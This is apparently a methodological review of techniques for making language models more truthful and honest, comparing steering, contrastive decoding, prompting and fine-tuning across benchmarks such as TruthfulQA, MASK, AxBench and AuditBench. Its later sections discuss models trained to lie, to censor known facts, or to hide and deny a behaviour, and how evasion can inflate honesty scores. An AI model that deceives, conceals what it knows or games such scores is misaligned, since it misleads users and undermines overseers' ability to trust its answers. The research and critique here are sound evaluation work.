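| Greedy only | 76.7 | 5.7 |

Greedy decoding beats AvisC on both measures, so the improvement could come from making answers less random. A contrast can do this even without the constraint. If the disturbed run scored every option equally, 2z − z* would double the gaps between options. With two options at 70% and 30%, the more likely one would rise to 84%.

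The same doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' new benchmark, where the model picks the one visible object from five options. Sampling scored 71.1%, VCD 69.2%, ICD 77.5%, SID 81.5% and AvisC 83.1%, so VCD fails here too. The other three methods may add useful information, since the benchmark removes the bias towards "Yes", but the answers were still sampled at random. Tripling the contrast strength raised AvisC to 87.2% and ICD to 83.2%, as sharper sampling would, although it lowered SID to 77.2%. Greedy decoding, or sampling at a lower temperature, would be the right placebo.

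Other recent methods change the model's internals and are tested against a stronger baseline, greedy decoding. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), which adjusts attention, reports that the share of captions with an invented object fell from 47.9% to 24.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports gains of 55 points under greedy decoding and 17 under sampling on four parts of the MME benchmark. A switch away from random sampling can't explain either result, but neither comparison is a placebo test.

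*Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) tests two other explanations for the gains from its steering method. With all captions cut to 64 tokens, the method still reduces hallucinations on four models, so longer baseline captions don't explain the gain. The paper also varies the steering strength in both directions. On the model Shikra, one direction lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 61.0% to 36.8% and the opposite direction raised it to 68.2%, as expected if the direction is meaningful. But on LLaVA-1.5, a small step in either direction lowered the share.

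Sandhu and colleagues ran the clearest placebo test of a newer method, though the method involves some retraining. They picked 32 attention heads linked to hallucination and trained a small adapter on those heads alone. On 200 images, 10% of captions then contained an invented object. With an identically trained adapter on random heads in the same layers, 40% did, which was no better than the baseline, so the choice of heads matters. But the full method, which adds a penalty during generation, also cut captions from 61 to 30 words and mentioned fewer of the real objects. The random-head adapter is a complete placebo only if it shortened captions as much.

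### How far this carries to text-only models

The results for images don't show that contrastive decoding fails on text. The push towards "Yes" arises because a disturbed image hides the objects the test asks about, so the output being subtracted leans towards "No". There is no obvious reason why DoLa's earlier layer or the smaller model in the original contrastive decoding would lean the same way. The constraint also can't explain gains on TruthfulQA's free-answer form under greedy decoding, because it has no effect there by itself.

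The warning about sampling also applies to any text experiment that compares a constrained method with unconstrained sampling. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) addresses this problem by testing the constraint without the contrast as a separate condition. It also cites earlier work in which contrastive decoding outperformed greedy decoding on reasoning, a gain that the constraint can't explain.

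Noise can also serve as a placebo in text models. *LoopCD* (2026) improves reasoning by contrasting stages of a language model that passes its text through the same layers repeatedly. Its control keeps the contrast rule and the constraint but subtracts a noise-corrupted version of the final stage. An equivalent control for DoLa would replace the earlier layer's scores with noise of the same spread, using greedy decoding and keeping the softmax. If free answers improved as much as they do with DoLa, the gain wouldn't come from facts that emerge in later layers.

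## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering method can pass a placebo test and still be a worse choice than a good prompt or a little fine-tuning. Few papers give all three approaches the same examples. A Google DeepMind team did so on two successive versions of Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model family. Steering did far better than prompting on the first version but no better on the second.

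### The Gemini project

The team hoped steering would add more than few-shot prompting or fine-tuning could, although few-shot prompting had beaten ITI in the ITI paper itself. They split TruthfulQA into 256 training, 256 validation and 304 test questions, then showed the models the answer options and scored them on MC1.

The team trained a steering vector with BiDPO, which adjusts the vector so that adding it favours the right answer over a wrong one and subtracting it does the opposite. They used the same 256 questions for the two alternatives, many-shot prompting and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For many-shot prompting, they put all the questions and their answers in the prompt. For LoRA, a fine-tuning method, they trained small extra matrices in every layer and left the original weights unchanged.

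| Accuracy (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash, first version | Gemini 1.5, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74.6 | 75 |
| Many-shot prompting | 78.8 | 95 |
| Steering vector | about 91 | 92.6 |
| LoRA | about 92 | at least 95 |
| LoRA and steering vector | 93.3 | no gain over LoRA |

On the first version, the steering vector gained 16 points, compared with about 4 for many-shot prompting and 17.8 for LoRA. On the second version, the vector gained 17.6 points and prompting gained 20. Steering no longer beat prompting, and the team ended the project.

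These scores don't show that prompting is better than steering on the second version. On 256 questions, the gap between 92.6% and 95% is about six answers, which is close to one standard error. The team also didn't state which model each second-version score came from. The 75% starting point fits Flash, but the published prompting curve is for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which rose from about 83% to just over 95%. If the 95% in the table is Pro's, the comparison mixes two models. The 12-point lead on the first version was nearly four standard errors, so its disappearance is much less likely to be due to chance.

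Other encouraging results failed too. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether an answer is made up, the vector appeared to raise accuracy from 25% to 56%. The team then found that its labels were reversed. Because there are only two possible verdicts, accuracy had actually fallen from 75% to 44%. The team should have been suspicious of the 25%, since guessing would have scored 50%.

With steering, the first version of Flash won 56.6% of head-to-head comparisons with the unmodified model on free-form answers, a barely significant lead. On the second version, steering made free-form answers slightly worse, which the team confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind. A group inside Google that had strongly preferred steering to a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) now strongly preferred the system prompt.

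### How a baseline ages

The unmodified and steered models' scores hardly changed between the two versions, but the gain from prompting with the same number of examples rose from 4 points to 20. The team concluded that the first version had been poor at learning from examples in its prompt.

LoRA's result supports this explanation. It gained 17.8 points on the first version from the same questions, so the questions contained plenty to learn. The first version could learn from them through training but not by reading them in a prompt. This made the prompting baseline weak, even though it had as many examples as the vector. A general claim that steering beats prompting would have held only until the next model upgrade. Comparing the vector with LoRA would have given a more durable answer, because steering did not beat fine-tuning on either version.

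Steering added as much to the second version of Gemini as to the first, but by then users had a simpler way to get the same improvement. This kind of ageing differs from the one Sun proposed, in which steering adds less to newer models because they already have the gains.

### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice data

It is also unclear what the models learned from those 256 questions. On the first version, training the vector on a single question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. A model can't learn much about the world from one question, but it might learn what right answers on this test look like.

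Alex Turner, who worked on the project and writes as TurnTrout, showed how much such knowledge helps. Someone could answer most of the 256 MC1 questions he examined by applying two rules to the answer options, without reading the questions. The first rule is to eliminate any answer that implies another one on the list. If one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only right answer. The second is to pick the odd one out, such as "nothing happens" in a list of disasters.

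| Way of answering | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4 |
| First rule where it settles the question, otherwise guessing | 57.1 |
| Always picking the odd one out | 73 |
| Both rules, in theory | 79.6 |
| Both rules, as applied by Gemini 1.5 Pro without the question | 66.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, second version, with the question | 74.5 |

Alex Cloud later pointed out that Turner had misapplied the first rule, so 57.1% and perhaps 79.6% are slightly too high. The 66.6% figure is safer because a program achieved it.

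HaluEval has a cruder flaw in its question-answering part, where invented answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, according to *Judging by the Cover*. Turner found that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters as invented is correct 93.3% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. This flaw could also affect Sun's controlled study, which trained its adapters on HaluEval to avoid contamination, because the adapters may have learned to prefer short answers.

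*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes a two-option version of the benchmark, with false answers chosen to resemble the true ones in format and length where possible. The odd-one-out rule no longer works on this version, but other clues remain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on half of the questions, showing it only the two answers to each, and it picked the right one 83% of the time on the other half (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*).

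*Judging by the Cover* reached 68.9% with a simple classifier that uses only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations. Negation matters most. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This difference is partly legitimate, because the right reply to a question about a misconception is often "no".

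Models don't necessarily use the shortcut. The benchmark's makers found little sign that unmodified models did, and Chandak and colleagues point out that a model which sees the question need not rely on such clues. The risk is greater for anything fitted to TruthfulQA. *Judging by the Cover* tested this with 131 new questions whose false answers had wording typical of true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% right, well below chance. It got 45.0% when trained on a cleaned set of 476 question pairs with most of the clues removed. Five of the nine kinds of classifier improved significantly when trained on the cleaned set.

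The Gemini vector, the many-shot prompt and the LoRA adapter were all built from TruthfulQA examples, so all three could have benefited from the same cues in the dataset. The comparison between them is therefore fairly even, but their gains over the unmodified model, which had seen no examples, are more doubtful. Some of those 16 to 20 points may reflect familiarity with the test, and the lack of improvement in free-form answers on the second version also suggests this.

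### AxBench: steering towards a topic

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that does not use TruthfulQA. It tested whether methods could make a model work a given concept into its answers, for example by expressing positive sentiments while explaining natural selection. The tests used instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each of two layers per model.

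A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and is 0 if any rating is 0. In the natural selection example, the prompted model got ratings of 1, 2 and 2, which gives 1.5. A steered model that wrote as if natural selection were a successful event got 1, 1 and 2, which gives 1.2.

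The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that researchers can add to the activations, and a label that a language model wrote based on texts that activate the feature. Autoencoders learn their features without labelled data, whereas most of the other methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

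The table averages each model's results across the two layers. The last column shows how well a method detects a concept in existing text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | – |
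| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (learned steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting scored highest overall, followed by fine-tuning, with autoencoders well behind. On the smaller model, prompting only tied with the best fine-tuning method. Its lead comes from the larger model, where its score rose by half while most other methods' scores barely changed. As with Gemini, prompting benefited most from a more capable model.

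Wu and colleagues did little to tune the prompts. A language model wrote one prompt per concept, and they scored one answer to each test instruction. For each steering method, they tried up to 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. Using separate instructions keeps this choice from inflating the score, but five are few for choosing among 14 strengths, so the search may often have missed the best one.

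The learned steering methods were also at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues, to save computing time, chose the training settings that gave the best concept detection rather than the best steering. Detection is a poor guide to steering in the table, where the linear probe is among the best detectors and the worst steering methods. Similarly, the probe's direction did worse than the difference of averages in Li and colleagues' tests of ITI. ReFT-r1 might have come closer to prompting if its settings had been chosen by steering score.

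AxBench doesn't measure truthfulness, and its tasks probably favour prompting more than a test of truthfulness would. Telling a model to mention baseball specifies exactly what it should do, but telling it to be truthful doesn't identify which of its beliefs are false.

### Did AxBench underrate autoencoders?

Two replies argue that it did. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it. They give each feature an output score, which measures how far boosting it raises the probability of the words associated with it. Then they drop the features with low scores. On the 9B model:

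| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, AxBench's result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, re-run without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, re-run with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, AxBench's result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench's result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The re-run alone accounts for about 30% of the apparent threefold improvement at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest the difference could come from the choice of instructions or from an unstable judge. The filter also changes the test, because each concept in AxBench belongs to one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept. The filtered scores therefore cover only the concepts that autoencoders handle well, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500.

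In the second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) go further. They suspected that the automatic labels were poor, so researchers were boosting features that stood for something other than what the labels said. They relabelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post by topic. They gave a feature a tag if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, applied the output-score filter and took the 50 best matches. On several forums, the autoencoders then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

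That comparison gave extra supervision to the autoencoders but not to LoRA. The autoencoders got human-made tags, a choice of the 50 best matches, and a strength selected with 15 instructions instead of five. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which had tested it on different concepts at different layers. The new concepts also seem to be easier. When they re-ran prompting with the new labels, it improved and stayed ahead, so LoRA might also have improved if they had re-run it.

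The new procedure searches through many features and tags and keeps the pairs that fit best, which also makes the task easier than the one users face. Someone who wants a model to discuss baseball needs a feature for baseball. When AxBench fixed the concept and used labelled data to find the best feature for it, the autoencoder did no better than before.

The reply still shows that poor labels made autoencoders perform worse. With the original labels, they were far worse than prompting at getting the concept into the text. The new labels closed most of that gap, with both methods given the same concepts and instructions. The result also held at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen hadn't used to develop the procedure. But they failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the autoencoders available for it, so the improvement may be specific to Gemma.

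Poor tuning can make a new method, as well as a baseline, look worse than it is. AxBench tuned each method separately for a fair comparison, but its autoencoder results depended on labels that nobody had checked. Each paper that replied to AxBench improved the method it was defending but did not change LoRA.

### Closing the gap with prompting

Steering may also trail prompting because of how it intervenes. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to the activations by running the same answer with and without the steering instruction and subtracting. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. ITI and most similar methods push equally hard at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the activation itself:

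a′ = a + α · max(0, w · a + b) · z

Here *z* is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and *w* and *b* are learned so that the steered model imitates the prompted model. The best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench. Their training can leave out answers in which the prompt failed, while someone who uses the prompt directly gets those failures too.

On truthfulness, a recent paper reports a large lead for steering. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove from the steering vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts, such as topic or style. They tested the method on AxBench and on TruthfulQA's free-answer form:

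| Test and model | Unmodified | Prompting | New steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 58.7 | 80.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-9B | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |

Prompting beats steering on AxBench but trails it by more than 20 points on TruthfulQA. This fits the idea that a request for truth is harder to follow than a request for a topic, but the prompt was also weak. It was a single short instruction that left Gemma 7.6 points below the unmodified model. The steering vector was built from labelled true and false statements, and Xenos and colleagues chose the strength that scored best. The method's other settings matter little, since fixed values gave 79.9 on Llama and 89.3 on Gemma. The comparison still lacks a prompt containing the same labelled statements, which is the kind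 of baseline that overturned the Gemini result.

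## Tests of honesty when the model knows the answer

In a test of honesty, the model knows the answer but is under some pressure to state a falsehood. On TruthfulQA, the problem is often that the model has its facts wrong, which asking for the truth can't fix. If the pressure comes from a user's instruction, a contrary instruction may be enough to stop the lie, but if it comes from training, an instruction may do nothing. An honesty prompt can therefore be a strong baseline on one test and useless on another.

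### How MASK measures lying

MASK contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each pairs a checkable fact with a human-written "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a press statement about poverty. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claimed new evidence, because these might change the model's belief instead of pressuring it to lie.

The test records what the model writes under pressure. It establishes the model's belief by asking the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adding two indirect questions. A judge model reduces each reply to a value, such as "above 5%" or "no clear claim", and a program compares the values. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

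The honesty score is

honesty = 1 − P(lie)

Under this rule, evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do false statements by a model with no consistent belief. Suppose a model is honest in 40 cases out of 100, evades in 20 and lies in 40, which gives it a score of 60. A method could raise that score to 100 without producing any more true statements, either by turning every lie into an evasion or by damaging the model until it had no consistent beliefs.

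Ren and colleagues report that models trained with more computing power know more facts but lie more often. Part of the increase in lying may come from this scoring rule, because small models more often lack a consistent belief and so have fewer chances to lie.

### An honesty prompt against a change to the activations

Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making models more honest. The first was to start the system prompt with a short instruction to respond honestly and truthfully. The second was LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), which measures how activations differ between honest and dishonest prompts, then trains a small adapter to shift the model's activations in the honest direction. LoRRA is a form of fine-tuning, but it uses the same kind of direction as steering.

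The prompt raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points, and LoRRA raised it by 6.6. On Llama-2-13B, LoRRA raised the score more, by 13.1 points compared with 8.8 for the prompt. With 1,500 examples, the standard error of a difference is at most 1.8 points, so the reversal is probably real. But the prompt was one generic sentence, and Ren and colleagues report no search for a better one, so LoRRA outperformed only an untuned prompt on the larger model.

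### Steering on MASK in 2025 and 2026

Later papers on steering omitted even that baseline. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steer every layer, most strongly in the middle of the network and less towards both ends. Their method raised the MASK scores of seven open models by 6.5 to 17.2 points. The largest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B, whose score rose from 20.8 to 38.0.

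The paper compares the method with no steering, steering at a single layer and, on two models, LoRRA. It leaves out honesty prompts and describes prompting in general as brittle against adaptive adversaries. But MASK's pressure prompts are fixed, so it has no adaptive adversary. A one-sentence prompt had already raised scores on MASK by 9 to 12 points.

Góral and colleagues tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on all of it, but that overlap is too small to explain a 17-point gain. Their test of the layer schedule is weaker. When they spread the same total strength over the layers in other ways, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.6 with a random spread, 24.3 with an even one and 11.9 with a band around the best single layer. Steering only that layer had scored 33.3. The band did worse than no steering, which suggests that the total strength was wrong for it, and they don't report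 tuning the strength for each spread.

Góral and colleagues also seem to use a different scoring rule from the original. Without steering, their seven models score between 14 and 28. The most dishonest of the well-known models that Ren and colleagues list lied in 63% of cases, which would give it a score of 37 under the original rule. Góral and colleagues therefore probably counted only openly honest answers as successes. If so, their gains can't come from evasion, but they also can't be compared with gains on the original score.

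The highest scores come from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake at work and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each one twice, once with a system prompt telling it to be truthful and once with one telling it to deflect. They then trained a classifier on the activations to get a direction for honesty and a boundary between truthful and deflecting answers.

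They then steered Llama-3.3-70B in three ways. The first adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary, one by moving them to a fixed target and the other by reflecting them across the boundary. The table adds two measures of general ability: accuracy on MMLU, and how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The AlpacaEval win rates come from the team's own post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

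| Method | MASK | MMLU | Wins against the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6 | 82.2 | (50%) |
| Same vector for every token | 77.1 | about 69 | about 9% |
| Move to a target | 81.2 | 65.8 | about 9% |
| Reflect across the boundary | 75.5 | 78.9 | about 42% |

The method with the best honesty score also lowers MMLU scores the most. Damaging a model can by itself raise its MASK score, so some of the 81.2 could be an artefact. The reflection method is more convincing because it raises the honesty score by 22 points and lowers MMLU by about 3. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength on their own scenarios and used them unchanged on MASK, so the gain there doesn't come from tuning on the test questions.

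The steering experiments on MASK did not include an honesty prompt. The paper's own scenarios do include one, but as a reference point rather than a competing method. In those scenarios, the unsteered model scored 93 out of 100 for honesty with the truthful system prompt and 24 with the deceptive one. Steering under the deceptive prompt raised the score to between 62 and 77. The paper lacks a comparison between steering and a well-written instruction to be honest, added after the deceptive prompt.

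Herbster and colleagues got those scores by steering every token, including the tokens of the deceptive prompt. When they steered only the answer, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from weakening the instruction to lie as the model reads it, and someone who controls the system prompt could delete that instruction instead.

### Anthropic's comparison on dishonest models

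In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a comparison of honesty techniques on models whose tendency to lie comes from training, so a user can't remove it. The comparison used five settings in which models state things they believe to be false. In three of these settings, researchers had trained the models to lie.

*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary, reports that simple approaches worked best. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Training only on data in which the model admits to an earlier deception raised it to 52%. Steering had a weak effect, which Herbster and colleagues put at a 15% cut in the rate of dishonesty, compared with about 60% for their own best method on MASK. On the same scale, the rise from 27% to 65% is a cut of 52%. These three cuts come from different models and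 possibly different tests, so they can't establish which method is best. They do show that steering papers need to include fine-tuning as a baseline.

Anyone who repeats the fine-tuning should check the data. One of the training files that Anthropic first released contained only dishonest answers, and training on it would have produced a very weak baseline. The team replaced the file and believes that its own experiments used the right one.

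A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many models trained to lie fail this condition, which makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. A post of the same name about the study covers seven families of such models and reports only limited evidence, in most of them, that the models believe the opposite of what they say. Anthropic's models could often identify their own false statements when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, so they had probably kept at least part of the knowledge they were contradicting.

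### Models trained to censor

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested models that Chinese companies had trained to censor political topics, rather than models made to lie for research. Qwen3 models often deny well-documented events, such as the destruction of Uyghur cemeteries, but occasionally describe them correctly, which shows that they know about them.

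The team had another model write 960 questions on 12 censored topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned each technique on 10 of these questions and tested only its best version on the other 90. A judge model compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts, which the team had collected from an uncensored model and checked with another.

The honesty prompt and the steering vector were tuned on the same questions here, a comparison that the papers on MASK lack. The best system prompt for Qwen3-32B called for complete honesty, while the best one for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B described it as a neutral encyclopedia. If the best wording changes even within one family of models, a single untuned sentence is a poor test of prompting.

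Three techniques worked best:

- fine-tuning on honesty data that had nothing to do with the censored topics
- few-shot prompting with 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions
- having the model continue a plain document, without the usual chat format, in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects the answer of a censored one

Neither steering nor the system prompt was on this list, though nearly every technique beat the unmodified model. The largest difference was on Qwen3-VL-8B, where the unmodified model revealed 26% of the facts over ten answers per question and the fine-tuned model revealed 73%. Few-shot prompting and the plain document also worked well on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Casademunt and colleagues did not try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size.

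Ten questions are few for choosing a prompt or a steering strength, so the tuned versions may not be the best possible. The search for a steering layer also covered only two points, halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. Herbster and colleagues argue that steering did poorly in Anthropic's study because of a badly chosen layer and weak training data. On Llama-3.3-70B they found the best layer about a third of the way through, where Casademunt and colleagues didn't look. But on Qwen3.6-27B they found it halfway through, one of the two points Casademunt and colleagues tried on their own Qwen models.

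The argument about training data has less support. Casademunt and colleagues tested one vector built from a single pair of answers, as in Anthropic's study, and another built from 306 pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive. The two performed about equally well, so more data of that kind wasn't enough to improve performance much, although the workplace scenarios that Herbster and colleagues wrote may be better data.

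### Is honesty the active ingredient?

Some of the successful techniques may work for reasons unrelated to honesty. When Casademunt and colleagues filled the prompt with random chat exchanges instead of truthful answers, the model still became notably more honest. They suspect that few-shot prompting helps mostly because having an earlier conversation in the prompt disrupts the model's tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, also helped, though less than fine-tuning on honesty data. Training on the same chat questions with answers from DeepSeek made the model less honest.

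These controls work like the placebos for contrastive decoding. The LessWrong post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* used another control on the same censorship questions. It compared training on true labels with training on false ones, and the model changed in the same way in both cases. A rise in honesty after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to be honest.

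This matters less for practical use than for a theory of how models lie. Random chat exchanges are an easy baseline to run, and a steering method that can't beat them isn't worth the effort. Steering also needs a control that uses a random direction, as Li and colleagues did for ITI. Góral and colleagues varied where they steered but report no such control, and Herbster and colleagues don't appear to have run one either. On MASK, this control would show whether disturbing the activations is enough to stop a model from complying with a request to lie.

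### Trained and prompted lie detectors

Simple baselines also do well at detecting lies, which is a different task from preventing them. Casademunt and colleagues showed censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Classifiers trained on the models' activations did worse than this method on Qwen3-32B and about as well on Qwen3-VL-8B, but needed less compute.

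In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise lies told by open-source models. On new kinds of lie, the trained detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them.

### When the prompt orders a lie

The case for steering is strongest where the model is told to conceal something, because an honesty instruction then conflicts with its orders. Glover's *Caught and Corrected*, a post from the company CapSen AI, tested this with prompts that ordered the model to hide a problem, such as a defect in a product it was selling. With those prompts alone, four models answered honestly 0 to 7% of the time. Adding a sentence that asked for honesty, even if the truth was inconvenient, raised this to between 1 and 11%, while steering raised it to between 77 and 99%.

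The gap is too large to be chance, and it shows that steering can override an instruction that a simple request can't. But the prompt was a single sentence, while steering required choosing a layer, strength and vector. Steering worked at only 3 to 9 layers per model, and too much of it made the model incoherent. Glover didn't report results for few-shot prompting or starting the model's answer for it, two techniques that got past censorship in the study by Casademunt and colleagues.

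One of Glover's examples also raises doubts about the scoring. The product was a battery that lost about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered model told the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and was "unfixable", and the judge gave this answer a perfect score for honesty. The model no longer hid the defect but now exaggerated it, and a judge that checks mainly for concealment will miss exaggeration.

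AuditBench is harder to pass by evasion or exaggeration. Its developers fine-tune models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, and an AI investigator has to work out what the behaviour is. Herbster and colleagues report that the investigator succeeded 42 to 44% of the time without steering and 83 to 91% of the time with their vector. The benchmark's original steering tool had reached only 35 to 39%, so the quality of the vector makes a large difference. These results are better evidence than the MASK scores because a model that merely became evasive or confused would not help the investigator. However, the published comparison does not include an honesty prompt or honesty fine-tuning.

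Their results from the game Among Us are less clear. Some players, the impostors, must lie to win, and steering them towards honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the reflection method. Herbster and colleagues left out uniform steering so that bad play by the impostors could not explain the change. But the target method reduces general ability about as much as uniform steering does, so the reflection method's 80% is the safer figure.

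No study seems to have shown that steering beats a well-tuned prompt on honesty. The censorship study tuned both, and few-shot prompting was among the best techniques while steering was not. That result covers two Qwen models and one kind of dishonesty, so steering could still work better on models like those in AuditBench, where a prompt has to overcome the model's training to deny what it does.

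## How to run a fair comparison

Researchers can compare steering with prompting fairly, for truthfulness or honesty, using existing benchmarks. They need to make a few decisions before seeing any scores and then treat every method alike. Each step below guards against a failure that has distorted published results or could do so.

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and the baselines | A strong rival goes missing, as few-shot prompting did from ITI's results on Alpaca |
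| 2. Divide the questions into training, development and test sets | Luck in choosing a setting counts as a gain |
| 3. Give every method the same search budget | The gain comes from tuning that the baseline never had |
| 4. Allow the same compute per answer | A method that runs the model nine times beats one that runs it once |
| 5. Share the scoring code and test it | A fault such as DoLa's bonus for long answers looks like knowledge |
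| 6. Use several judges, and report length and refusals | A change of style passes for a change in truthfulness |
| 7. Use the test set once, and compare answers question by question | The test set turns into a second development set |

### Baselines to choose in advance

Six baselines cover the most likely alternative explanations for a gain:

- greedy decoding, which shows whether the method does more than remove random sampling
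- the best temperature, which costs nothing to change
- a tuned honesty prompt, in case the model only needed a clear instruction
- few-shot examples from the method's own training data, which show what the data can do without the method
- chain of thought, which shows what the model gains from reasoning first
- a small fine-tune on the same data, such as LoRA

Leaving out one of these can reverse the conclusion. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of debate on nine benchmarks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a plain single answer in 34 of 45 cases. But across four models, no version significantly beat chain of thought in more than 20% of cases. On MMLU, the original version of debate scored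 74.7%, about 9 points above a plain answer (65.3%) and 6 points below chain of thought (80.7%).

The baseline's prompt should also contain every instruction in the method's prompts. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a version of self-critique called self-correction. On a constrained writing task, the original paper had reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0, but its request for feedback described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved that information into the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

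"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found that some studies had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Without it, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds of self-correction. No method in a comparison should have access to the test answers.

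### Matching the search

Researchers can measure tuning in at least three ways, and someone who wants a particular result can game each of them.

| What to match | How to game it |
|---|---|
| Number of settings | Give the baseline forty nearly identical settings, or a range in which it does badly |
| Number of development questions | Try many more settings on the same questions, or start from settings that earlier work tuned on the benchmark |
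| Compute | Count only the final search, or pick expensive settings for the baseline so that it gets few trials |

The search range is the hardest choice to keep fair, since Cooper and colleagues showed that it can decide which method wins. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) accepts that the range is a choice, but argues that declaring one is more principled than picking single points. A declared range shows what the researchers considered relevant, and others can criticise or extend it.

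Published default settings also reflect uncounted tuning. ITI's 48 attention heads and intervention strength of 15 came from a search on TruthfulQA questions, so a new comparison on TruthfulQA that starts from them gives ITI extra tuning budget. Researchers should either search again from scratch or disclose the earlier tuning.

The rule for choosing which score to report must also be the same for every method. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a table in the min-p paper gave the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0 instead of 50.1) but the lower of two for top-p (50.1 instead of 50.4). This gave min-p a lead of 1.9 points. The lead would have been 1.6 points with the higher rate for both methods, and less than 0.1 with the lower rate for both.

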